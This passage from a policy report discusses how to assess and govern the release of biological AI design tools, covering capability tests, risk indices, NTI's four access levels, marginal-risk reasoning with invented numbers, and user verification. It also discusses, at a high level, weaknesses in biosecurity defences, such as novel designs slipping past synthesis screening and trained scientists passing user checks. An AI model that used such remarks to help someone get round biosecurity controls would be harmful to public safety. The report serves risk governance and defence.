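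| A pathogen or toxin resists drugs or other countermeasures | Designing resistance |
| Existing immunity protects less well | Designing immune escape, including in viral vectors |
| A population becomes more susceptible | Designing agents that affect particular groups |
| **Category 2** | |
| A pathogen spreads more easily in humans, causes worse disease in them or evades their immunity (three separate outcomes) | The corresponding Category 1 capabilities, applied to human pathogens |
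| Someone makes, reconstructs, uses or transfers a pandemic pathogen | Helping with the laboratory work or carrying it out autonomously; helping to get round controls on acquiring the pathogen |

For several of these outcomes, the list also includes methods for producing large amounts of data that could train such a tool. Pannu and colleagues call their examples illustrative. In May 2025, they considered only one of them, the design of viral variants that evade immunity, to be fully realised and scientifically validated.

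They would evaluate Category 2 first because a pandemic pathogen can keep spreading after its release, whereas toxins and pathogens that do not spread can kill many people but do limited damage. This priority differs from ordinary laboratory safety, which gives more attention to smaller, more common accidents. In their 2024 paper, they argue more bluntly that evaluating every model for every possible biological misuse would be infeasible, and that attempting it would sacrifice too much knowledge and weaken preparation for outbreaks too much.

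This approach fits the purpose of a standard much better than the others do. It would apply equally to small and large models, and to new and old viruses. It also extends easily to conventional software, because the list doesn't depend on how a tool works.

Careful reviewers could still disagree about three of the four examples. The gene-therapy model would fall outside the policy's wording on immunity, which concerns "a human or veterinary pathogen or toxin", but Pannu and colleagues give the optimisation of viral vectors as an example of the corresponding capability. The interaction predictor looks harmless, but someone could use it to predict whether a viral protein binds to a protein on human cells, which is a question about host range. The broad genome model might have any of the listed capabilities, but nobody has shown that it has one.

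Much of the disagreement comes from confusing the property a tool works on, the agent it works with, and how well it performs. The list covers properties in detail. For agents and performance, the 2024 paper offers the general criterion of whether a capability would "substantially simplify, accelerate or enable" work that could cause a pandemic or similar widespread harm. The paper describes the acceleration as difficult to quantify.

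A reviewer should also consider what people will use the tool with. Pannu and colleagues would judge each capability by the harm it could do in combination with other advancing capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) concentrates on tools for design, optimisation and experimental planning, especially when AI agents use them. Chan and colleagues note that a system can be more capable than its underlying model when the model can plan and call on outside tools. Testing a design tool alone could therefore understate what an ordinary user could do with it and a good agent.

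The list follows a policy that the White House has since replaced, so a standard should include its own list of properties instead of referring to whatever US policy is current.

### The Global Risk Index

The Global Risk Index, published by CLTR and RAND Europe in September 2025, is a large attempt to apply a capability test to real tools. According to Zakaria, the team assessed the misuse-relevant capabilities of each of the 57 shortlisted tools, as well as its maturity and availability, then combined the two assessments into one score.

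To judge capabilities, the team wrote a rubric based on how someone could misuse each type of tool. For a tool that predicts the properties of pathogens, for example, a reviewer considers whether it could identify features that would make disease worse or treatment less effective. For a tool that plans and automates experiments, the reviewer considers whether it could help produce a dangerous agent at scale. Reviewers who work through the same questions are more likely to agree than reviewers who only ask whether a tool seems dangerous.

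The team selected 57 tools for their potentially frontier capabilities. It rated 13 of them Red, including eight that were fully open, and 15 Amber, and found that the other 29 (51%) needed no immediate action. This is decent evidence that a capability test would not flag every good tool as harmful, as some people fear.

The composite score, however, is the wrong measure for a publishing standard. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes the high misuse potential of the top tools to both "dangerous capabilities and accessibility". Combining the two helps a government see which tools to worry about now, but a publishing standard has to decide how accessible a tool should be. Under a composite score, a capable tool would get a lower grade if its developer had kept it private, and the developer could then cite that grade as a reason to release it. A standard should therefore use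 only the capability part of the score.

Chan and colleagues report that the Index showed no correlation between a tool's misuse-relevant capabilities and its accessibility. Developers as a group were apparently not restricting access to their more hazardous tools, at least in this small sample.

The Index does not name the 57 tools. Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues (2026), in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, a paper from a weekend-style research competition, interpret this as a deliberate precaution, because a public ranking of hazardous tools would show people who want to cause harm which ones to look for. They tried using Epoch AI's database instead, but had to leave out well-known protein models that it classes as general-purpose, and found that another influential tool was not listed at all. Withholding the names may be right, but it prevents outsiders from checking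 whether two reviewers would give a tool the same score.

RAND is working on a successor, the Risk Index Observatory, which will track new tools as they appear. It includes a calculator that would give developers a risk estimate based on a model's characteristics and their plans for deploying it. The same entries should always produce the same estimate, though two people could still describe one model differently. RAND stresses that the result will not be a safety certificate.

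### NTI's four risk levels

Carter and Butchello offer developers a simpler method that ends in a grade. They adapted the misuse scenarios from the Index, and a developer starts by considering how far its tool could help someone to carry them out. Three additional factors can raise the level:

- The developers trained or validated the model with new experimental data. Such a model may have abilities that no tool based on public data has, especially if the developers produced pathogen data on a large scale or in repeated rounds as they refined the model.
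- The model can produce working designs that differ greatly from anything in nature. Experiments that confirm the designs raise the concern further.
- The model generalises, meaning that it works across a wide range of organisms or their parts.

This is a substitute for a full risk assessment, which would also estimate how likely a particular kind of attacker is to succeed. Such an assessment requires knowledge of how people develop biological weapons and where they usually get stuck, and Carter and Butchello acknowledge that many algorithm developers have no access to this expertise.

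They do not say how much each factor should count, and adding the factors up would put their own examples in the wrong order. The broad genome model generalises very widely and, if it generates sequences, may also produce novel designs, while the gene-therapy model is unlikely to generalise at all. Yet they put the gene-therapy model at level 3 and the broad genome model at level 2, presumably because the gene-therapy model has a specific worrying ability and nobody has confirmed the broad model's general one. Another reviewer could reasonably rank them the other way round.

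The scenarios don't settle the model's rating. Those for tools that design viral vectors concern viruses or other agents "with significant weaponization or harm potential", and AAV hardly fits that description. A reviewer who applied this wording literally would put the gene-therapy model at level 1 or 2.

A level can also become outdated without any change to the tool. "Not experimentally validated" stops being true once any laboratory shows that the tool's designs work. This happened for one kind of design when experiments showed that some bacteriophage genomes generated with Evo and Evo 2 worked.

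More worked examples would probably help more than a longer list of factors. Four examples are too few to show where the boundaries lie, and the most useful additions would be pairs of similar tools on either side of a boundary, with the reasons for each decision. The standard's maintainers could then ask several reviewers to rate the same new descriptions independently and check how often they agreed. If the ratings often differed by two levels, the standard would not be ready to restrict anything.

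### "If-then" thresholds

Even when reviewers agree on a grade, people may argue about how to respond to it, and they will argue hardest when a finished tool is waiting for release. An "if-then" threshold settles the response in advance by specifying which measure follows if a tool reaches a stated capability. In 2025, the National Academies recommended an if-then strategy that started with data. If someone collected a certain dataset, the government would watch for the capability it might make possible.

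RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures* reports that participants in a RAND workshop strongly supported replacing broad hypothetical scenarios with specific, measurable indicators of risk. RAND's December 2026 report on risk thresholds, by Berke, Lee and colleagues, applies this approach to biological AI tools. Its premise is that no existing mechanism ties guardrails to specific advances in these tools, and that current oversight is not equipped to respond to a new capability in near real time. It also lists actions policymakers can take to prepare before a tool reaches a threshold.

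Early thresholds for chatbots show how much the wording matters. Pannu and colleagues describe an Anthropic threshold that a model crossed if it helped people answer advanced questions relevant to bioweapons with 25% greater accuracy than with Google alone. Two people with the same test results would agree on whether a model had crossed it. Outsiders could not check, however, because the company had not published the questions. One of OpenAI's early thresholds was for a model that "enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector". This wording describes the danger more directly but leaves the reviewer to decide what counts as enabling.

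If-then rules suit the broad genome model particularly well, because its risk level depends on evidence that does not exist yet. The rule might require an expert panel to reassess the model within a month if experiments confirm its designs for any virus that infects animals. For the gene-therapy model, the trigger could be evidence that the method also works on an unrelated virus. These rules would avoid heavy restrictions based on a guess, and both developers would know in advance what would prompt a reassessment.

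The method works only for capabilities that somebody has anticipated. A standard would also need a general provision for unanticipated ones, which would inevitably be vaguer than the thresholds.

### Measuring capability safely

The main objection to all the capability-based schemes is that measuring capability is expensive and sometimes unsafe. To find out whether a newly designed protein or virus works, someone usually has to make and test it. If the design is dangerous, testing it means creating what the standard is meant to prevent. Pannu and colleagues point out that an accident during such a test could cause harm even if nobody misused the tool.

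Evaluators have more practice with chatbots, which they can question in plain language. Models that read and write DNA need other methods, and few exist. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) evaluated several biological risks but left out biological foundation models because no standardised benchmarks existed for them. As of May 2025, Pannu and colleagues knew of no published third-party biosecurity assessment of a model trained on biological sequences or structures. It is unreasonable to expect a university group that has just built its first model to devise its own evaluation method.

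The usual solution is to test the tool on a harmless task that requires the same skill. The US government has asked for such tests, which it calls "peaceful proxy" evaluations. If the concern is that a tool could predict which mutations make a virus more dangerous, an evaluator could ask it to predict the effects of mutations on harmless proteins and compare its answers with existing laboratory measurements, so nobody has to make anything new. The evaluation of Evo 2 took roughly this approach, using an existing benchmark called ProteinGym that tests how well models predict the effects of mutations.

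The bacteriophage experiment can also serve as a proxy for the design of whole viruses, since it used viruses that infect only bacteria, but such results are difficult to interpret. Chan and colleagues cite later work which found that viable designs from Evo 2 stayed evolutionarily close to known phages, and other work in which its sequences lacked features of real genomes such as their long-range organisation. A reviewer who inferred from the phages that the model could design a human virus would go well beyond the evidence.

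Proxies can also understate a tool's hazard. The pathogen model, the most hazardous of the four tools, is specialised for a few dangerous organisms and might do badly on unrelated harmless proteins, so a general proxy could wrongly clear it. A fairer test would use a close but mild relative of the pathogen. Using a closer relative is likely to make the test more accurate but also more dangerous.

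Reviewers may not need a proxy for this model, because its developers have already compared it with experiments on real variants. They will normally report its accuracy in their paper to persuade other scientists that it works, and reviewers can start from those results. The models that take a lot of work to assess are mainly broad ones that could do many things, only a few of which their developers have tested.

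The amount of work also depends on how many tools need a close assessment. The Global Risk Index team assessed about 5% of the tools it found. A standard could use the simpler tests as a filter, and send a tool for assessment if its training data include detailed measurements of pathogens, if its description mentions a property on the list, or if it can generate whole genomes. Of the four examples, only the interaction predictor would not be sent for assessment. The filter should flag doubtful cases, because an unnecessary assessment is a smaller problem than a missed tool that could be dangerous and stay online permanently.

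For the tools that remain, the standard could combine the property, the agent and the quality of performance in one test:

A tool is potentially harmful if there is good evidence that it can predict or design a listed property of an agent able to cause serious harm, well enough for a skilled user to rely on the result.

The pathogen model meets this test and would belong at level 3 or 4, depending on the pathogen and the model's accuracy. The broad genome model does not meet it yet and would stay at level 2, with an if-then trigger to reassess it on new evidence. The gene-therapy model works on a listed property but not on a dangerous agent, so under this wording it would also be at level 2, unless its method turned out to work on other viruses. NTI's level 3 is more cautious, and a standard that adopted it should state that designing immune escape in any virus qualifies.

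A standard would need to define "well enough" with a number for each property. For the effects of mutations, benchmarks such as ProteinGym already provide a scale, and a committee would have to choose a threshold on it. For whole genomes, reviewers would have to judge from a handful of experiments like the phage experiment, and they would probably disagree more often.

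## How much a release adds to existing risk

A tool can meet the test for potential harm and still be reasonable to publish. An equally good tool may already be online, or the tool may speed up a step that was never the obstacle to causing harm. A decision about release should depend on marginal risk, which is the risk the release adds beyond that already posed by existing tools and knowledge.

The argument for restricting a tool has five premises:

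1. The tool helps with a harmful task.
2. The same help is not available elsewhere.
3. Someone able and willing to cause harm would use it.
4. Later barriers, such as laboratory skill and synthesis screening (the checks DNA makers run on orders and customers), would not stop that person.
5. The expected harm is greater than the benefit lost through the restriction.

Most of these premises can be partly true. If screening stops nine in ten attempts, a release is a tenth as dangerous as it would be without screening, but it still adds some risk. Finding a weak premise therefore weakens the case for restriction but doesn't defeat it unless the premise is completely false.

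### Help with a harmful task

The bacteriophage experiment with Evo and Evo 2 is the best evidence that a specialised tool can help to produce a working virus. In *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, King, Driscoll and colleagues (2026) report that they made and tested nearly 300 designs, of which 16 (about 5%) produced working phages. These differed from all known natural phages. A mixture of designed phages also overcame bacteria that had become resistant to the natural virus, while a comparable mixture of natural phages did not.

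That could help treat resistant infections, but it is also concerning, because a virus that gets past its host's defences can be useful or very harmful depending on the host.

Experts disagree about how far the phage result applies to other viruses. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, Patrick Cai, a professor of synthetic genomics, argues that it matters far beyond phages because the models seem to be learning the design principles behind genomes in general. *From prompts to genomes*, a paper on AI sequence design, is more cautious, noting that a generated genome can look like a real one and still fail because a virus also depends on how its genome is packaged and on its host. The phage team were specialists who adapted the models to one small, well-studied family and filtered thousands of candidates, so their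 success is weak evidence of what a less skilled user could do.

The model may also have contributed less than the result suggests. A reviewer on PREreview, a site for public reviews of preprints, praised the laboratory work but wrote that the 2025 preprint of the phage paper lacked explicit baselines, so it was hard to tell how much of the advance came from the generative model. Good engineers might have produced some working phages with older methods. Measuring the model's marginal contribution would require giving a similar team those methods and comparing the results.

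### Help from other sources

Much of what an attacker would need to learn is already public. Batalis (2024) notes in *Anticipating Biological Risk* that scientific papers contain detailed protocols and lists of materials so that others can repeat the work, and that researchers have modified pathogens for decades without AI. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats an open model's added risk as minimal if the model only replicates what is already cheap and accessible. It adds that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with what is already available.

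But public information isn't necessarily easy to use. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, compared novices who could use several leading chatbots with novices who had only the internet. On eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, the chatbot users were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. An earlier OpenAI trial with 100 participants, described by Chan and colleagues, found that GPT-4 gave at most a mild gain over internet access alone, and the gain was not statistically significant.

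Zhang and colleagues' study was small, with 10 participants from outside science and engineering and 47 from within, and everyone knew which group they were in. It didn't test specialised design tools, but it is relevant to who could use them, because some of the tasks involved coding, and a lack of programming skill used to keep most amateurs away from such tools. The study also didn't compare a new tool with the software experts already use, which would be the relevant comparison for them.

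The most serious problem with comparing a release to what is available elsewhere is that each release changes the baseline. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could let the total risk grow exponentially, even if no single developer adds much. For example, if ten successive releases each made misuse 10% easier, misuse would become about 2.6 times as easy.

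A standard could measure added risk against two baselines. Comparing the new tool with what people can get today shows what withholding it would achieve. Comparing it with what people could get at a fixed earlier date shows how much the total risk has changed since then, which may be a reason to strengthen other defences or limit further open releases. Neither baseline should count a hosted tool with effective checks on its users, because an attacker may not get access to it and its provider can still withdraw it.

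If a competitor will soon release an equivalent tool, as happened within six months of AlphaFold 3, withholding the first tool only delays access until then. The delay may still be worthwhile if somebody uses the time to improve screening or develop a vaccine.

### People who would use it

Some evidence suggests that people with worrying aims try to use AI for biology. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that between December and August, Anthropic disrupted five potential cases of people using its models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Two of the cases involved gain-of-function research on dangerous viruses. Anthropic concluded that state actors of concern have links to significant dual-use research and routinely evade its access controls, but it did not conclude that Claude was already making biological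 threats imminent. The company acknowledged that intent is hard to determine, so some of these users may have been doing legitimate work.

Bettelheim and Owens also describe a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70% of whom thought that AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, or will within two to three years. The survey measures opinion, and nobody has a record of attacks to check it against.

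One could object that a release adds little risk because very few people want to cause a pandemic, and most of them couldn't use a protein design tool. How strong this objection is depends on which attackers one expects. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) argue in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* that if there are only a few sophisticated attackers, scientists can share easily discovered information widely, since those attackers probably know it or will soon find it. But if there are many unsophisticated attackers, publicising even easily discovered information can be risky, because many of them would never have found it on their own.

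Chan and colleagues make a similar distinction for AI. They expect lone actors to gain information and troubleshooting help but still be limited by their practical skills, while an organised group can pool its members' skills and equipment. States may gain relatively less because they can already do so much, but even a modest gain could matter more in a well-equipped programme. Specialised tools have so far been most useful to trained people, which suggests that organised groups and states are the main concern. That may change. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that general-purpose agents can now operate such tools for less skilled users.

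Anthropic could find its five cases because Claude runs on computers that the company can monitor. A person who downloads a biological AI tool and runs it privately leaves no record for its developer to check, so the lack of known misuse of open tools is only mildly reassuring.

### Barriers after the design

Batalis divides the route to biological harm into planning and physical execution. AI design tools mostly help with planning. An attacker would still have to obtain materials, produce the agent and release it, and could fail at each step. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* contrasts this with cyberattacks, which a model can carry out entirely on computers.

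*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether chatbots help novices overcome the laboratory barrier. In the trial, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete tasks that model the steps of producing a virus, using a harmless virus. Of the 77 people who could use leading chatbots as well as the internet, 4 (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 (6.6%) who had only the internet.

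The chatbots may still have helped a little. Chatbot users got further through most of the procedures, and after pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that chatbots made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the uncertainty range, 0.74 to 2.62, includes no effect. So few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of completing the core tasks. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, since models and users' skills keep improving.

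The trial shows that novices find laboratory work very hard, so a better design alone would have done most of them little good. But a trained virologist already has the skills these novices lacked and might need only a good design. The trial provides no evidence of how much a specialised design tool would help such a person.

Some researchers also think that others overrate the laboratory barrier. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis that argues this and an experiment in which a laboratory robot assembled DNA using instructions written by an AI model.

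Synthesis screening might stop an attacker who has the necessary skills. But many screening systems look for similarity to known dangerous sequences, so a tool that designs unfamiliar sequences could make screening less effective. Microsoft has studied this possibility. A developer who counts screening as a safeguard in a risk assessment should consider whether the tool weakens it.

The barriers are also not independent. A group with enough money and expertise to get past one is more likely than average to get past the next, so multiplying the barriers' average failure rates would understate the risk from the most capable groups.

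### Test scores and real-world risk

Full trials like Hong and colleagues' are slow and expensive, so most evaluations of AI in biology are benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) reviews what these evaluations measure and how far the measurements are from an estimate of real-world risk. Such a review can help identify missing evidence, but developers can't use it to determine how much a particular design tool would help an attacker.

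*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) finds that general-purpose models help a lot with information and substantially with biological design, but that their effect on the whole process, from plan to harm, is low and uncertain. On a test of practical virology questions, leading models score around 52%, against about 22% for experts. Anthropic's Mythos model did better than three-quarters of the human participants on a sequence design task. Anthropic regards that result as an early sign of design ability, necessary but not sufficient for a more serious capability.

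Benchmarks can also become uninformative. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* finds that models quickly reach top scores on the published benchmarks, and that the tests nearly always miss some complications of real laboratory work. The scores still have some value, though. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, agree that many tasks no longer distinguish between models, but find that recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks that researchers think are relevant to real risks.

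A high score on a prediction benchmark is even weaker evidence of a specialised tool's marginal risk, because it doesn't show whether the tool lets anyone do something they couldn't do before. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and Casper (2025) call for assessments with clear controls and realistic conditions, and for more attention to models built for biology. A useful trial, which none of the studies above ran, would give some trained biologists the new tool and others the best existing software, set both groups the same harmless design problem, and test their designs in a laboratory.

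### Helping well-meaning users more than attackers

A release that would help attackers might still help everyone else more. Lewis and colleagues propose estimating how much a piece of information would help good and bad actors, then disclosing it in the way that "maximally disadvantages" the bad ones. For a biological AI tool, this means looking for a form of release that keeps most of the benefit and removes most of the help to attackers.

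CIDRAP's *AI-created bacteriophage overcame resistant bacterial strains, but experts emphasize need for safeguards* reports that Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University found the phage experiment's result promising but said that nobody should use such methods to generate viruses that infect humans, animals or plants. They recommended leaving sensitive viral sequences out of training data. This would make a model much less useful to an attacker, while researchers could continue to develop phage treatments, which don't need data on human viruses. The same restriction would limit a tool meant to design vaccines against human viruses more.

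Secrecy can also harm the people it is meant to protect. Lewis and colleagues describe a team that reported a new type of botulinum toxin in 2013, believed that existing antitoxins did not work against it, and withheld its genetic sequence. Withholding the sequence limited how many groups could work on a treatment. When other laboratories later examined the organism, their results contradicted the team's claims about both the sequence and the antitoxins. Wider disclosure might have corrected the mistake sooner.

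The severity of the worst case also matters. Lewis and colleagues thought the toxin could be used as a weapon of terror but would not cause a global catastrophe, so they saw a case for at least limited disclosure. They set a higher bar for disclosing a 2001 experiment in which a modified mouse virus killed vaccinated mice, because somebody might apply the same idea to smallpox.

Sometimes publishing research and withholding it both carry risks. Publishing experiments on how bird flu might spread between mammals could help an attacker, but withholding them could make it harder to spot a dangerous natural strain.

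### An example with numbers

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that openly releasing a tool adds 1 in 100,000 to the yearly chance of an event that kills a million people. The release then adds 1,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 10 expected deaths a year. In almost every year it would kill nobody, and the average is 10 because of the very small chance of a million deaths.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) recommends estimating each step of a scenario without AI first and then with it, to find the difference. Here, the 1 in 100,000 could come from three estimates:

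- A capable group makes a serious attempt using the tool once in 50 years on average, or 0.02 times a year.
- The tool raises the group's chance of getting a workable design by 5 percentage points (0.05) compared with other available tools.
- A group with a workable design gets past all the later barriers once in 100 attempts (0.01).

Multiplying these gives 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000.

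The tool also saves lives through better drugs and vaccines. Suppose it saves 100 lives a year if anyone can download it, 95 under managed access, and none if it is withheld completely. Suppose also that managed access prevents nine-tenths of the added risk. The table shows the net lives saved each year when we change one assumption at a time.

| Illustrative assumption | Open release | Managed access | Better choice |
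|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 100 − 10 = 90 | 95 − 1 = 94 | Managed access |
| Open release adds a chance of 1 in a million | 100 − 1 = 99 | 95 − 0.1 = 94.9 | Open release |
| Open release adds a chance of 1 in 10,000 | 100 − 100 = 0 | 95 − 10 = 85 | Managed access |
| Managed access saves only 80 lives through research | 100 − 10 = 90 | 80 − 1 = 79 | Open release |
| Managed access prevents only a third of the added risk | 100 − 10 = 90 | 95 − 6.7 = 88.3 | Open release |

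If the other inputs keep their starting values, managed access is better when open release would add a yearly chance of more than about 1 in 180,000. Halving the original 1 in 100,000 would make open release the better choice, and nobody can estimate such a small chance that precisely. The calculation is still useful because it shows which inputs people disagree about. Someone who favours open release may think misuse is less likely, or may doubt that access controls work.

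Uncertainty about the risk raises the expected harm in this example. Suppose a developer considers added chances of 1 in a million, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 equally likely. The middle value gives 10 expected deaths a year, but the average of the three gives 37, about nine-tenths of which come from the highest value. Lewis and colleagues also treat uncertainty about a hazard as a reason for caution in most cases, because underestimating the hazard has worse consequences than overestimating it.

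The benefits can be just as uncertain. Suppose a natural pandemic has a 2% chance of starting each year, and open access to the tool would save 1,000 more people in that pandemic than managed access would. Open access would then save 20 more lives a year on average, which more than offsets managed access's original lead of four. A developer who counts unlikely catastrophes but leaves out unlikely benefits will restrict access too much.

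If a rival is going to release an equivalent tool openly in six months, choosing managed access over open release makes a difference only until then, and saves two lives instead of four. Managed access is still the better choice on these numbers, but the benefit may no longer justify the cost of setting up an access programme.

### Why irreversibility favours staged release

Only open release is permanent, although the table presents both choices that way. A developer can make a managed tool public later but cannot recall weights that others have already copied. In a staged release, the developer starts with limited access and widens it as evidence comes in.

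Suppose that open release would add either 1 in a million or 1 in 10,000 to the yearly risk, with both equally likely, and that a year of testing would show which. Open release now would save an average of 49.5 lives a year: 99 if the risk is low and 0 if it is high. Starting with managed access and moving to open release only if the risk is low would save an average of 92 a year from the second year on. Permanent managed access would save about 90. Most of the gain over immediate open release therefore comes from avoiding a high-risk release that nobody could undo, and a little comes from opening the tool if the risk is low.

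An early stage limited to approved users works only if somebody tests the tool during it. Otherwise, after a year, researchers have lost time and the developer faces the same decision. Good behavior by approved users is weak evidence of what anonymous users would do, so the developer has to rely mainly on tests of the tool's capabilities.

At the National Academies workshop in 2025, Richard Sever of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory Press supported deciding incrementally how much to reveal. Jim Brase of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory doubted that this would work for something like a biological design system, which a person either has or doesn't have. He added that once anybody has access, the product is "out of your control". This is a strong objection to gradually giving copies to more people, since a single recipient could leak the tool, but a weaker one to hosted access, because users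 never receive the weights.

Waiting also helps because a tool's risk can change after its release. The Frontier Model Forum describes how AI agents may coordinate several biological tools across a whole project, from scientific reasoning to laboratory automation. A design tool that only specialists could use at release may become easy for others to use once such an agent exists. New training data or cheaper DNA synthesis could have a similar effect. In the worked example, if later technology let attackers get past the remaining barriers once in 20 attempts instead of once in 100, the expected deaths from open release of the same tool would rise from 10 a year to 50.

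Comparing a tool with those available on the day of release therefore isn't enough. Lewis and colleagues recommend considering how hazardous the information is likely to become, for example if a technique it depends on will soon be much cheaper. A developer could ask what a capable agent might do with the tool in two or three years, though any answer would be partly guesswork.

Later developments can also reduce the risk. A better open tool may make the old one irrelevant to attackers, and better vaccines or screening may make attacks less likely to succeed. The developer of a managed tool can widen access if the risk falls or tighten it if the risk rises. After an open release, the developer can no longer tighten access, so a rise in risk can only be met by strengthening other defences.

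## Which forms of release each risk level should allow

Developers already use many options between putting everything online and keeping a tool secret. In Epoch AI's database of biological models, about 58% have open code for running the model and 46% have public training data, but only about 23% have open weights. Google DeepMind lets anyone use a version of AlphaFold 3 on its server, but gives the weights only to people who show an academic or other non-commercial affiliation. The start-up EvolutionaryScale offers its protein model ESM3 through an API and openly provides a smaller version for academic research. Companies often limit access in these ways to protect their business, but the same limits can serve biosecurity if a standard ties them to a tool's risk level.

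### NTI's access table

Carter and Butchello's framework for NTI sets out who may have a tool at each of its four risk levels. It distinguishes giving people the full model, with limits on passing it on, from giving them hosted access, with oversight of their use.

| Risk level | Full model (code, data and weights) | Hosted access through an API |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (very low) | All users | All users |
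| 2 (low) | Identifiable, legitimate users | All users |
| 3 (medium) | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4 (high) | Identifiable, legitimate users whose specific project needs the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use the tool |

Above level 1, hosting a tool instead of distributing it lowers the required checks by one level. A developer who can't carry out the checks for distributing a level 3 model could host it and carry out the level 2 checks instead.

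Under this table, only level 1 tools qualify for open release. That is strict enough to exclude Evo 2, which anyone can now download. Evo 2 is a broad genome model like NTI's level 2 example, and some of its phage designs have worked, so it belongs at level 2 or higher. Its developers would have had to ask people to identify themselves before giving them access.

The table also has no row for a tool that nobody outside the team should have. Even at level 4, a person with a suitable project can get the full model. At the National Academies workshop, one participant thought that researchers should stop work that looked likely to produce something extremely dangerous, and Nick Sofroniew of EvolutionaryScale agreed that nobody should pursue research with a high probability of misuse.

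For extreme cases, a standard could add a narrower form of access than either column. Carter and Butchello describe a group at a US national laboratory that built a detailed model of how epidemics would spread in the United States. When a federal agency has a question, the group runs the model, briefs the agency on the results and helps interpret them, so the agency never uses the tool itself. This would be far too slow for an ordinary design tool, but it might suit one with only a handful of legitimate users.

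### Checks on users

The table depends on what "legitimate" means in practice. Carter and Butchello suggest checks that build up from one category of user to the next:

| Category of user | Suggested checks |
|---|---|
| All users | None |
| Identifiable, legitimate users | Automated check of an email address or phone number. Affiliation with an institution or group that has a legitimate interest in biological AI tools, shown by an institutional email address, membership or a reasonable explanation. A look at the website if the institution is unfamiliar. |
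| The same, with a reason to use the tool | A phone or video call, or government-issued identification. A link to the scientific community, such as publications, an ORCID (a researcher's identification number), conference participation or a company with a relevant mission; failing these, a reasonable explanation. A training module on preventing misuse, if one is available. |
| The same, with a specific project | Project plans, which the developer verifies through grant documents, evidence of institutional support or oversight, or contact with a colleague who knows the plans. |

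Carter and Butchello adapted these checks from the ones DNA makers use on their customers. The checks in the second row resemble those for customers ordering harmless DNA, and the stricter ones resemble those for customers ordering a sequence similar to a pathogen's. For risky orders, DNA makers often go further and ask for a biosafety officer's signature. Carter and Butchello accept lighter checks because a tool supplies only information. That reason doesn't apply to a tool that also controls laboratory robots, and they say such tools may need more oversight.

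The checks would keep out most anonymous users and probably many automated ones. They would be much less likely to stop a trained scientist in a state weapons programme, who may well have an institutional address, a list of publications and a plausible project. Specialised tools currently help trained people most, so the checks are weakest against some of the people who could do the most damage. Even so, a scientist who passes them has to leave a name that investigators can follow up later.

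*Know Your Scientist* (2026) argues more broadly for verifying users, on the grounds that content-based restrictions, such as keyword filters, suit biology poorly. That is a good reason not to rely on filters alone, but verification alone has gaps too. For example, it can't detect that someone has stolen a legitimate user's account, whereas a sudden change in the account's queries might reveal the theft.

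### Licences and monitoring

A licence sets out what users may do with a copy. For level 1, Carter and Butchello suggest an ordinary open-source licence such as the MIT licence, which lets people use, change and redistribute software as long as they keep the copyright notice and the licence text. At level 2, the licence should allow sharing only with other identifiable, legitimate users. At levels 3 and 4, the licence should forbid further sharing.

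For the higher risk levels, they suggest asking for a signature instead of a click on "I agree". Developers could also let users work with the weights inside a protected computing environment that prevents downloads. If a tool has built-in safeguards, the licence can require users to keep them. No standard licences of this kind exist yet, and several of the organisations Carter and Butchello studied said templates would help.

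Under the level 2 terms, a professor who passes the model to a colleague has to decide whether the colleague is legitimate, and the developer never learns that another copy exists. A better rule would require recipients to send colleagues to the original download page. This would take each new user a few minutes and give the developer a single list of the people who have the model.

Hosted access lets the developer monitor how people use a tool, so the developer doesn't have to rely on a signature. Even simple monitoring of the number and pattern of a user's queries can reveal unusual use, and the developer can verify heavy users again. A system can also flag requests outside a tool's normal purpose, such as asking a general-purpose tool for designs related to a high-risk pathogen. The developer can then question the user or refuse the request. Some APIs let users train the hosted model further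 on their own data, which the developer also needs to monitor because it may give the model new abilities.

Carter and Butchello acknowledge that many of these methods are underdeveloped. A vaccine researcher could easily trigger the same flag as an attacker, so a flag should normally prompt questions before a ban.

### A level 3 tool from start to finish

Suppose a university group has built NTI's level 3 example, the gene-therapy model that designs immune-evading variants of AAV. The details below are invented, but the checks are NTI's.

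Before posting a preprint, the group assigns the risk level and lists everything it could release: the paper, the code, the training data, the weights and the designs. The training data are public virus genomes and the model is small enough to train cheaply, so anyone with the training code could rebuild it. The group therefore puts the training code under the same restrictions as the weights. It also considers how much detail to put in the paper. In *ReproBAIT*, Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that AI coding agents could substantially reproduce some published tools from limited information, though they had limited success with a highly complex one.

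The group then puts the model on a hosting platform. A doctoral student working on a treatment for an inherited eye disease signs up with a university email address. The platform confirms the address and the affiliation, and the student can start designing variants without giving a reason.

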